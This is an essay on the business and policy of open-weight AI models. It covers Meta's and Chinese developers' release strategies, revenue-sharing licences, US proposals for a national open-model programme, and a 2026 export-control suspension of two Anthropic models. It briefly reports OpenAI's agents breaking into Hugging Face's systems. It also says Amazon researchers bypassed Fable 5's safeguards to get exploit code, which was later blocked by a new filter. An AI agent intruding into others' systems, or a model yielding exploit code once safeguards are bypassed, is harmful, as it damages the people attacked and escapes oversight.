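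On the same day, Zuckerberg promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had launched as a closed model five days earlier (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). In Meta's accompanying essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that people and institutions can check one another's power only if many of them have capable AI. He also wants American open models to be the best in the world, and asks Washington to ease limits on training data instead of restricting foreign models.

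In the essay, Zuckerberg commits Meta to releasing only "some open source models", and the essay contains a commercial reason for holding others back. He writes that competitors copy innovations within months, but people always want the most advanced model, so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". On that reasoning, Meta gives up little by publishing a model once it has a better one to sell.

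Meta's releases have followed that pattern. On 15 October it published Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, ten weeks after the closed version. By then it had released the stronger Muse Spark 1.3, and The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Meta had not decided whether to open that model. Three days before the open release, Meta had unveiled two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, according to AFP's *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026).

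Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model, but it trails the best Chinese models at coding. It scored 76.4 on one programming test, against 85 for Kimi K3, though it did better on a test of software tool use, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). The Indian Express reported that Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 all beat it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well agents complete coding tasks. Arab 48's scores come from Meta's own table, and Meta has no reason to understate its results, so the deficit is probably real. Moonshot had published K3's weights eleven weeks earlier.

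Analysts explain Meta's return in different ways. Lambert calls it "strategically flooding the zone with tokens", at the expense of companies that sell them. Patience sees it as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware Meta does not control, and Meta did work with Apple to make Muse Spark Open run on two Mac Studio computers. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* points to business customers, who face rising inference costs and want control of the models they use.

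The licence counts against Lambert's explanation. A company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue must sign an agreement with Meta before it sells access to Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. If Meta mainly wanted to push its rivals' prices down, it would let every host compete to sell the model. The terms make more sense if Meta wants developers to adopt the model but also wants a share of any large hosting business that follows.

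### Google, OpenAI and Microsoft publish below their best

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* puts their reasoning a tier below the frontier, near that of o4-mini, a small model OpenAI had launched four months earlier. Two days after releasing the gpt-oss models, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a closed model. The largest version of Google's Gemma 4, from April 2026, has around 30 billion weights, about the same as Muse Glimmer, and Google keeps its Gemini models closed. Microsoft published the 14 billion weights of Phi-4 in early 2025.

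Models of this size cost their makers little. Most run on a laptop or a single graphics card, and people who use them that way would probably not have bought much from the maker's data centres. A company that has a large closed model can also train a small one on that model's outputs, as Meta did with Glimmer. The small models still get developers used to the company's tools, which matters more now that Chinese models compete for the same developers. These companies will probably keep paying for small, useful models whatever happens to the rest of the market, but they have shown no willingness to publish their best models.

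Microsoft has even less reason to train a large open model. It rents out computing and can already offer other developers' models, so, like AMD, it profits from good free models whether or not it pays to develop them. At the end of August 2026 it was negotiating with Moonshot to host Kimi K3.

State of AI counted a major developer as having turned back to openness only if it released, or committed to releasing, a model at or near the frontier and explicitly justified the decision by American competitiveness or policy. The gpt-oss models were too weak to meet this test. Muse Spark Open comes closer, since Zuckerberg makes the argument about American leadership in his essay, but Meta already had stronger models when it published the weights.

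### Start-ups that depend on open weights

A start-up has no advertising or chip sales to pay for its models, so it relies on investors until customers bring in enough money. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection in 2024. It raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $8 billion, and in 2026 it held talks about a round that would value it at $25 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America's Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*. Reflection has not published its revenue. The Apache licence on its model, Beam, lets any host sell the model, so Reflection has to earn money from services to businesses and governments. In March 2026 the US government brokered a deal under which Reflection will help South Korea develop its own AI.

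Those services would have to become a large business, because Reflection's computing contracts alone cost between $2 billion and $3 billion a year. Red Hat, the best-known company to earn its revenue from supporting free software, took in about $3.4 billion in its last year before IBM bought it in 2019, 26 years after it was founded. Red Hat also shared the cost of developing the Linux operating system with thousands of outside contributors, while Reflection pays for all of Beam's training.

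Lambert sees a further difference between models and Linux. Improvements to an operating system accumulate, whereas developers replace model weights every few months. Outsiders can contribute better data or code to a published recipe, but somebody has to pay for a new training run before anyone benefits. He concedes that some weights stay in use longer, since many companies still use workflows they built on Llama 3.

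Mistral releases the weights of only some of its models. In 2025 it kept Mistral Medium 3 for paying customers and published Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, led a €1.7 billion investment in Mistral that year. That money would not cover one year of Reflection's computing contracts, so Mistral has a strong reason to share costs, as it is doing with Nvidia on the base model they are building together.

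Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Its main product is Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open models, including those of other developers. Lambert calls Tinker the most popular tool of its kind. Tinker's customers need a good open model to start from, so Thinking Machines gains when open models improve, even if they don't choose Inkling. But customers can also start from models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, so Thinking Machines doesn't have to pay for frontier training to stay in business.

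Arcee, another American start-up, has a much smaller budget. It says it spent about $20 million training Trinity Large, a 400-billion-weight model released in January 2026. A small team can evidently train a large open model cheaply if it knows which methods to use, though Trinity Large was not near the frontier at release.

These companies compete for capital with the closed developers. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture money committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. Low prices do not guarantee sales. The Daily Upside describes a study of 6,800 tasks in which models with lower prices ended up costing more than expensive ones on a third of the tasks, because they took longer and sometimes failed. Lambert names Databricks, an American data company,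 and the Chinese start-up 01.AI among the developers that have stopped training models, though he considers them exceptions so far.

### Why Chinese developers publish their best models

Chinese developers release much stronger open-weight models than Google or OpenAI do. Moonshot is short of chips, so it benefits when other companies run its Kimi models on their chips. Alibaba has cloud capacity to sell and has invested in Moonshot, so it can profit from Kimi as well as from its own Qwen models.

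None of this has yet produced a profitable business. The New York Times found that Chinese AI companies have no clear strategy for making money, according to Herald Business. They charge so little for their services in China that losses grow with the number of users. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, published some of the few hard figures in the prospectus for its January 2026 share listing in Hong Kong. It reported revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million) for 2024 and a net loss of almost 3 billion yuan, or more than nine yuan for every yuan of revenue.

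Investors have covered the losses. Moonshot was worth $20 billion when it raised money in May 2026 and $50 billion by October. DeepSeek sought 50 billion yuan in its latest round and was close to raising at least 80 billion yuan ($12 billion). Both plan to go public in 2027, Moonshot probably in Hong Kong. The sales that Moonshot gives up by publishing its weights are trivial compared with these sums, and the fame of its free models presumably helps it raise money. Moonshot can rely on investors only while they expect it to earn a great deal later. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research told Herald Business that an initial public offering can pay for the next training cycle but cannot create sustainable revenue.

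State money clearly lowers the cost of releasing Chinese models too, but it is hard to say by how much, and nobody has shown that it pays for most of them. In the foreword to a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, published in November 2026, the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party write that leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses thanks to state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, took part in Moonshot's $2 billion funding round, but an investment fund belonging to Meituan, a private delivery company, led it. Several Chinese cities also pay part of AI firms' bills for rented chips.

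The committees believe that Beijing also has a plan, in which Chinese companies first make foreign users dependent and then raise prices. They note that China's State Council ordered the building of an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a state academy described a strategy of cheap technology exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They cite the new licences as evidence that the second stage has begun.

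Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, gives a different account. It describes open source as "sharing, collaboration, and co-creation" and accuses Washington of turning a technology that belongs to everyone into a geopolitical weapon. This account is no more neutral than the committees'. In September the newspaper's *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026) presented Moonshot's talks about a share of American cloud companies' revenue as proof of Chinese success, so the newspaper considers open source compatible with charging for it.

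The history of these Chinese companies fits a commercial explanation better than a central plan. Moonshot began releasing its models' weights after a closed model failed, and it tightened its terms when it had a model that foreign companies badly wanted and a share sale to prepare for. An American start-up might have done the same. The Chinese government also seems less certain of its aims than the committees suggest. The committees themselves report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, which would undo a plan to make the world dependent on them. According to Herald Business, officials want national champions but also want to keep the benefits in China.

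Even if Beijing hopes to create dependence, publishing weights is a poor way to do it. Moonshot cannot withdraw Kimi K2.5 from companies that have already downloaded it under easier terms. It can only charge for later models, which customers can refuse. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the maker of Cursor, an American coding tool whose Composer 2 model builds on Kimi K2.5, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models.

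### Licences that ask hosts for a share

Cursor also shows why a developer might want better licence terms. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 at an implied value of $60 billion, three times investors' valuation of Moonshot in May. Composer 2 accounted for only part of that value, much of which came from Cursor's product and customers. But earlier Kimi licences required large users to do little more than display the model's name, as Interconnected notes, so Moonshot had no claim on what those users earned.

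Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from its K3 model, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. Those talks were at an early stage, but Moonshot has already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms. A deal with any of the three would be the first big one between a Chinese AI firm and a major American cloud company. Alibaba also wants revenue-sharing deals with large users of its newest open model.

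A host that spends *c* on computing per million tokens and owes the developer a fraction *r* of its revenue must charge at least *c*/(1 − *r*) to break even. A 30% revenue share therefore raises the host's break-even price by 43%, which leaves it less room to undercut the developer. The developer also earns something on every token the host sells.

A 30% share of K3's list price of $3 per million input tokens is 90 cents. At that rate, a developer that had spent $500 million on training would recover it after about 560 trillion tokens, the amount Fireworks processed for all its models in two weeks of August 2026. Recovering the cost would take much longer than two weeks, because no single model gets all of a large host's traffic and hosts often bill repeated input at a discount. Even so, the developer of a popular model could plausibly recover its training costs this way.

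Early prices suggest that the licence works as intended. Willison (2026) reports that when Moonshot published the weights, seven providers were already selling K3 through OpenRouter, most at the same $3. These prices may also reflect how much computing such a large model needs.

Collecting the money is harder. Reuters reported that Moonshot and the American companies had not agreed on how to split revenue, who could see which data, or how to audit the number of tokens a host sells. Contracts also expose a Chinese developer to American law. The US government can do little about a file that anyone can download, but it can stop an American company from paying Moonshot. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist.

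Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open sets the same threshold of $20 million, so Chinese developers are no longer the only ones trying this approach. DeepSeek still lets anyone host its models for free. Lambert sees the new licences as one sign that developers are becoming more restrictive. Another is that fewer of them now publish their base models, which outsiders find easiest to retrain. He thinks a lot depends on whether the licences bring in enough money to keep near-frontier open models viable.

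### How well revenue predicts a company's stance

In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed a letter against early restrictions on open-weight models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* argued that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Companies' conduct only partly fits this argument.

| Company | Main income | Stance that this predicts | What the company did |
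|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | For open weights | Signed; publishes its own models |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud | For | Signed; publishes only small models |
| Meta | Advertising | For | Signed; closed Muse Spark in April 2026, then opened an older version |
| Google | Advertising, with growing sales of cloud services and models | Mixed | Signed; publishes only small models |
| OpenAI | Access to closed models | Against | Signed; published gpt-oss, but has warned about the dangers of open models |
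| Anthropic | Access to closed models | Against | Did not sign; keeps Claude closed |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud | For | Publishes most Qwen models; sells its newest Max model by subscription |
| Moonshot | Access to its own models | Against | Publishes its best models, with conditions for large hosts |

Nvidia and Anthropic act much as their sources of income would predict. OpenAI's signature is a partial exception, because signing a letter requires almost nothing of a company. Whether a company publishes its models is better evidence of its position. OpenAI opposes restrictions on open models while keeping its own best models closed. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI likewise sells access to its Grok models and has joined an alliance that Nvidia founded to defend open models.

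Moonshot earns its money in the same way as OpenAI and Anthropic, yet it gives away its strongest models. Its rank in the market explains this better than its source of revenue does. Few customers would have paid for Kimi in its early days, so Moonshot lost little by publishing it. When K3 came close to the best American models, Moonshot began asking hosts for money. Meta published Llama's weights while it was behind, withheld Muse Spark's when it reached the top five, and released those of an earlier version once it had better ones to sell. Alibaba's newest Max model fits the same pattern.

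Eight companies are too few to establish a rule, and some cases are hard to interpret. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that increasingly capable open models are harder to control, because a developer cannot revoke or update weights once it has released them. He may be right and sincere, but the argument also suits Anthropic's business, so the company's conduct cannot show whether concern about control or commercial interest matters more. DeepSeek is a better test of the pattern, since it has strong models, billions in new funding and a share sale planned for 2027, but still puts no conditions on companies that host its models. If it keeps those terms after new shareholders start asking for profits, neither revenue nor market position will have predicted its behaviour.

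## The case for a national open-weight programme in the United States

American companies' own interests lead them to publish mostly smaller or older models, and Chinese developers supply most of the best open weights. A growing number of American researchers, companies and politicians want the federal government to improve the supply of American open models. They make economic arguments, which would apply to an open model from any country, and arguments about rivalry with China, which require the model to be American.

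### What users gain and sponsors cannot collect

About two dozen companies and groups, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, put the economic case to lawmakers in July 2026, according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*. In their open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, they argue that start-ups, universities and established businesses can build on an open model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect open weights to increase competition among model developers, cloud companies, chip makers and firms that build applications. A customer that holds the weights can also keep its data to itself, adapt the model and move it to other machines, so no single provider can lock the customer in.

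That control mattered to Hugging Face in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems. When its staff asked frontier models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute's think-tank proposal *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

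Most of these benefits go to people other than the sponsor, which is the standard reason to expect a market to supply too little of something. Suppose a model costs *F* to train and is worth *W* more to its users in total than the next best model. The sponsor collects a share *s* of that value through chip sales, licence fees or reputation. A company will pay for the model only if *sW* is greater than *F*, but the country gains whenever *W* is greater than *F*. If training costs $500 million and the sponsor can collect a tenth of the value, the model has to be worth more than $5 billion before a company will pay for it. No company would pay for a model worth $2 billion, although it would be worth four times its cost.

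*W* is very hard to measure, and the signatories do not try. Mozilla estimates that open models take a far smaller share of AI revenue than of AI use, which suggests that *s* is small. This is little help in estimating *W*, because people may well use free models for work they would not have paid much for.

A subsidy is wasted if *sW* already exceeds *F*, because the company will release the model anyway and the government's money only adds to its profit. A federal grant for Nemotron would probably be wasted in this way, since Nvidia can easily afford the models and has its own reasons to publish them. A programme would do more good by paying for things that companies now withhold, such as training data and, in the United States, permissive licences. The Manhattan Institute reports that 81% of Chinese releases with more than 20 billion weights carry Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, compared with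 29% of American ones.

The signatories ask for much less than a national model. They want the government to widen access to computing for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want lawmakers to leave ordinary distillation alone and address unlawful copying of closed models through narrower rules. They concede that developers lose control of weights after release, but argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

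The list of signatories has since grown to about 270 names, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Anthropic is the most notable company that has not signed. Many of the other signatories host AI models, invest in AI companies or build products on top of models, so they would benefit from free weights that someone else had paid to train. Their argument may still be right, but the letter is better evidence that people want open models than that anyone is willing to pay for one.

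### Why the model would have to be American

On economic grounds alone, an American hospital has no reason to prefer an American model. If Kimi K3 is free to use and just as good, an American equivalent adds almost nothing to *W*. The case for a national programme therefore depends on whether a model's origin matters.

Nathan Lambert's *Towards American Truly Open Models*, published in Interconnects in August 2025, argued that the United States needs a national open-weight programme. Lambert first called his campaign the American DeepSeek Project, then renamed it the ATOM Project, for American Truly Open Models. It collects signatures supporting its goals and does not raise money. When it started, Lambert counted at least five Chinese laboratories whose open models matched or beat the best American one.

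Lambert describes open models as the raw material of AI research. Closed developers spend most of their resources on their next product, so he expects open research to produce more of the ideas that will matter in two to ten years. His main precedent is Google's publication of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Researchers have already used Alibaba's Qwen models for much of their work on reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Lambert thinks that if the United States has no leading open model, its researchers and businesses will keep building on Chinese ones, giving their developers the influence that comes with supplying a shared tool.

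American researchers who experiment on Qwen still publish their results, and American companies can use them, so working on a Chinese model does not by itself move the research to China. Lambert's worry is more serious for future models. If a developer closes its next model or attaches conditions to it, as Moonshot did with K3, users who have built their tools around that family have to switch or pay. Lambert also wants a leading model released with its training data and intermediate versions, which Chinese developers seldom provide. Without the data, a scientist often cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had seen the answer in training.

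In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and a partner committee reported on Chinese models and compared them with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The two committees that reported in 2026 think AI models could be worse, because companies adapt and rename them until they are hard to trace. But they estimate that replacing a model takes months, not years, and a company can often do it without changing hardware. The comparison holds better for models built into other products than for models that a company calls through a standard interface.

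The committees found that American companies already use Chinese open models widely, though much of that use is hard to track. Their inquiry, which began in April 2026, also examined whether American strategy leaves firms to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was telling Congress that Chinese firms distil American closed models and that developing more open-source AI at home is key to pushing back (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026).

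The American supply of open-weight models improved during this campaign with the release of Beam and Muse Spark Open. A national programme would now mainly have to improve quality and licence terms, whereas in August 2025 it would have had to create most of the supply.

### Ten thousand chips for each laboratory

The ATOM Project proposes giving a few laboratories enough computing power to train leading open models, on condition that they release them. Lambert originally called for at least one laboratory with 10,000 or more leading chips, and for several clusters of that size across the country. The project now calls for several such laboratories on its website. Lambert wants the money concentrated because many small grants would leave every recipient unable to train a large model. He wants more than one recipient so that a single failure does not end the effort and the groups can learn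 from one another.

A cluster of 10,000 chips made sense as a starting point because it could produce good open models, though it could not keep pace with the closed frontier. ATOM's yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format most common in training. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that training open models such as Kimi K2.5 takes roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The cluster could do that in about two weeks, which leaves most of the year for experiments. GPT-5's estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations would take a little over six months.

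Lambert gives no budget. Renting 10,000 chips for a full year (8,760 hours) at an assumed $2 an hour each costs about $175 million. Newer chips cost more. The table also includes 200 staff at an assumed $1 million each, since Lambert says teams of fifty to a few hundred people usually train the top models.

| Yearly cost | One laboratory | Three laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips at $2 an hour | $175 million | $526 million |
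| 10,000 chips at $4 an hour | $350 million | $1.05 billion |
| Chips at $4 an hour and 200 staff | $550 million | $1.65 billion |

Three years at the highest figure would cost about as much as the programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. The table omits licences for training data and help for users, and it assumes that the cluster stays the same size. If training costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year, the rate found for frontier runs in academic work that Grogan cites, the $175 million becomes $420 million in the second year and $1 billion in the third.

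The threshold already looks out of date. Reflection used about that many chips, each several times as powerful as an H100, for one stage of training Beam, which trails Kimi K3. In 2025 Lambert thought a leading model needed 200 to 600 billion weights or more, and K3 has over four times the top of that range. Beam is a young company's first model, so it is not a fair test of what a well-run public programme could do, but Reflection's computing contracts of $2 billion to $3 billion a year are a better guide to the cost than $175 million.

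Choosing the laboratories would be difficult too. In November 2025 the ATOM Project listed the American developers of open models and named four to watch most closely: the Allen Institute, Nvidia, Arcee and Reflection. It put Meta among the doubtful cases, commenting that its priorities were changing. Eleven months later Reflection had justified its place by delivering a serious model, but the most capable American open-weight model, at least by Meta's account, was Meta's. The list came from people who follow the field for a living, and a federal agency would be unlikely to choose better. ATOM proposes backing several laboratories and accepting that some will disappoint, which is reasonable but multiplies the cost.

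Some of ATOM's supporters could also benefit from a national programme. Its signatories include the head of the Allen Institute, a research director at Nvidia, and academics such as Percy Liang of Stanford, which also trains open models. Anyone with the expertise to advise on such a programme is likely to have a similar interest.

### The House committees' initiative

The House committees recommend a national open-weight initiative that includes public computing, shared evaluation, lawful access to American frontier models for training, and anchor demand (a government promise to buy). Tom Uren, who writes about cybersecurity, calls the recommendation "great" and sees it as an admission that trying to slow China's laboratories has not worked as hoped (Uren 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*).

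For public computing, the government would lend machines to "qualified" American developers, much as ATOM proposes. Shared evaluation is the cheapest part. A small developer cannot easily afford to test whether its model helps people make weapons or breaks under attack, and a common testing service would spare each developer from building its own. As a rough guide to the cost, FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a draft House bill from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and set up shared testbeds for public and private laboratories.

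Lawful distillation of frontier models would probably do the most to reduce costs. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong closed model and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tolerate this for small models but forbid customers from using it to replicate a leading one, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The committees suggest working out how American developers of open models could legally train on transcripts from frontier models. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against this. Their objection would be reasonable, because the policy would help competitors give away a cheaper version of what they sell. Voluntary licences would avoid this conflict, but closed developers would want a high price for them.

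The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with the committees' aim of punishing Chinese companies for distilling American models without permission. If an American developer lawfully distilled Claude and published the weights, those companies could download them and train on the model as much as they liked.

Anchor demand works poorly for a model that anyone may host, because a federal agency that buys tokens from the cheapest host pays the developer nothing. The government would have to pay the developer directly, for instance through a yearly contract to adapt the model to agencies' needs and supply new versions. Such a contract is a subsidy in practice, though the government gets a service for its money.

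The committees would also create demand for American models by excluding Chinese ones. A Department of Homeland Security order already bars DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. The committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models and to work under federal contracts, Mint reports. They would also remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and bar the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Congress would not have to fund a ban, because contractors would bear the cost. The committees' figures show that American models cost, at the extreme, 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, which suggests that a ban would be expensive for contractors until a good American alternative exists.

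The committees' partial answer to the problem of picking developers is a contest like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. No vehicle finished DARPA's desert race for driverless cars in 2004, but five finished the next year, and Stanford University's team won $2 million. Because a prize rewards results, officials don't have to guess in advance who will succeed. But entering a race is far cheaper than training a near-frontier model. If three equally able companies each spend $500 million on an entry, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, so the prize alone would justify the cost only if it exceeded $1.5 billion. A prize would therefore work best for smaller problems, such as finding cheaper training methods, or alongside free public computing.

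Federal money would also give politicians a way to influence a model's answers. President Trump's July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" already requires agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A developer that depended on federal contracts would have reason to please whoever held office. This objection is particularly awkward for those supporters of a programme who criticise Chinese models for repeating Beijing's official views.

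Political control is less dangerous in an open-weight model than in a closed government one, because outsiders can test the open model for slant and retrain it. A fully open release would also let them inspect the training data. The government could reduce the risk further by lending chips under published criteria, through a body such as the National Science Foundation, and leaving the model's content to the developer. Keeping government money out would not remove political pressure, since Trump had no grant to withdraw when he helped to get Nvidia's chief executive reinstated.

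### An antitrust safe harbour in return for weights

The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade that would need little public money. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so rival AI companies that cooperate too closely on security risk being sued. The leading laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal guarantee that they will not be liable for cooperating against threats such as the theft or distillation of their models. Under the proposal, any laboratory that claimed this protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had found each one safe enough to publish.

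The schedule matters because American releases are now voluntary and irregular, so businesses cannot plan around them. Regular releases would also give hosts American models that they could compete to serve. Officials would not have to choose among laboratories, because any laboratory could accept the terms.

The institute admits that its conditions leave little room. Each release would have to be better than the Chinese alternatives, safe to publish and no threat to the laboratory's intellectual property. The capability gap is about four months on public tests, so a closed model older than that is usually no better than what users can already download. To be useful, releases would have to come sooner, while the models still give their makers a lead worth protecting. If the true gap is six to eight months, the conditions leave more room, but a laboratory would still be giving away a model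 that it could sell.

The safe harbour is also probably not worth that much to the laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already begun sharing information to detect distillation, The Straits Times reports. A safe harbour would give them legal certainty, but they are evidently willing to cooperate to some extent without one. They would most likely decline the institute's terms, or offer small models like those OpenAI and Google already publish. To rule out such small models, Congress would have to define "capable" strictly, which would make the laboratories more likely to decline. The trade would be more attractive if it included something else they want, such as federal contracts.

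### What Congress and the administration have done

The main bill on open models is much more modest than any of these proposals. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026). Five days later it was on the agenda in House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026), and the subcommittee approved it that day. The bill goes next to the full committee.

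The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to find out what stops people from adopting American open models, work with companies and start-ups, and develop policies to support adoption, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The department would also assess models from "foreign adversaries" for risks to data, supply chains and national security, and publish comparisons of their cost, performance and adoption with those of American open models. Evans's summary doesn't mention public computing, a promise to buy the models or money for training.

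The bill is therefore aimed at adoption, but the larger problem is that the American models are, in Uren's words, "just not as good as the Chinese ones". The published comparisons could still be useful if the department is willing to publish results that embarrass American companies, since a regular official measure of the gap would show whether any later programme was working. China's Global Times accuses the bill's supporters of double standards for promoting American models while publicising only the risks of foreign ones. The accusation is partly fair, because the risk assessments cover only foreign models.

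The definition of an American model could also cause trouble. Evans's office says models must come from "U.S. persons" and that models from covered nations or entities they control do not qualify. But the Manhattan Institute notes that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 started from Chinese models. Evans's summary does not make clear whether a Chinese base model retrained by an American company would qualify.

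Other federal policies encourage open models but don't fund large ones. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading American open models but left developers to decide whether to release weights. The government lends computing to academics through a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, and the National Science Foundation helps fund the Allen Institute's models. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee has approved the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the research resource permanently in law, as part of a bipartisan package (*Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*). Lambert supports the resource but says it spreads computing too widely to produce a leading model. The federal government has done more to restrict Chinese developers, through chip controls and the DeepSeek ban, than to help American companies replace the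 models those developers supply.

The November 2026 elections make the timing worse for Evans's bill, which lapses unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats will control the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. The Republican chairmen who wrote the House report will no longer control which bills their committees take up.

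Democratic leaders have so far talked mostly about investigating Nvidia, chip exports and safety incidents at AI companies. They have reason to support parts of an open-weight programme, since public computing for universities already has backing in both parties. But some proposed safety measures would be hard to apply to open models. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Officials could use that power on a closed model at any time, but on an open model only before its release. A Democratic version of the programme would therefore probably need compulsory testing before release. The Manhattan Institute's plan already includes such testing, but Evans's summary of his bill does not mention it.

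## The case for open models in countries without a frontier developer

A national programme in the United States could start from laboratories that already train frontier models. Most countries have no such laboratories, and their ministries, banks and hospitals rent the best AI from American companies. For these countries, the case for open weights depends on what happens if the supplier or its government cuts them off, as the American government did with two frontier models in June 2026.

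### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the company received an export-control order covering both, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order required a Commerce Department licence before Anthropic gave access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

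The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, it wrote code demonstrating an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied allies a capability they could get from a Chinese competitor.

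On 26 June Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos came back first for approved American organisations, so foreign partners who wanted it for cyber defence had to wait longer.

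The order's legal basis was new. Washington had restricted exports of AI chips, but never the use of a model running on a company's own servers. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A ruling in the customer's favour would make it harder to issue another such order, at least until Congress acted.

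Allied governments objected to the order, but they also tried to regain access. At the G7 summit on 17 June, French President Emmanuel Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction and said France would spend more on its own AI industry, according to Newsday (2026). Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that he was also exploring access through trusted partners, which would leave Washington to decide who qualified. A European Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2026) that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". At the summit, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, urged the G7 democracies to produce the world's second most capable AI as well as the first.

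The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the order as the moment a feared "kill switch" became real. It also describes two earlier cases. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after Washington imposed sanctions on him.

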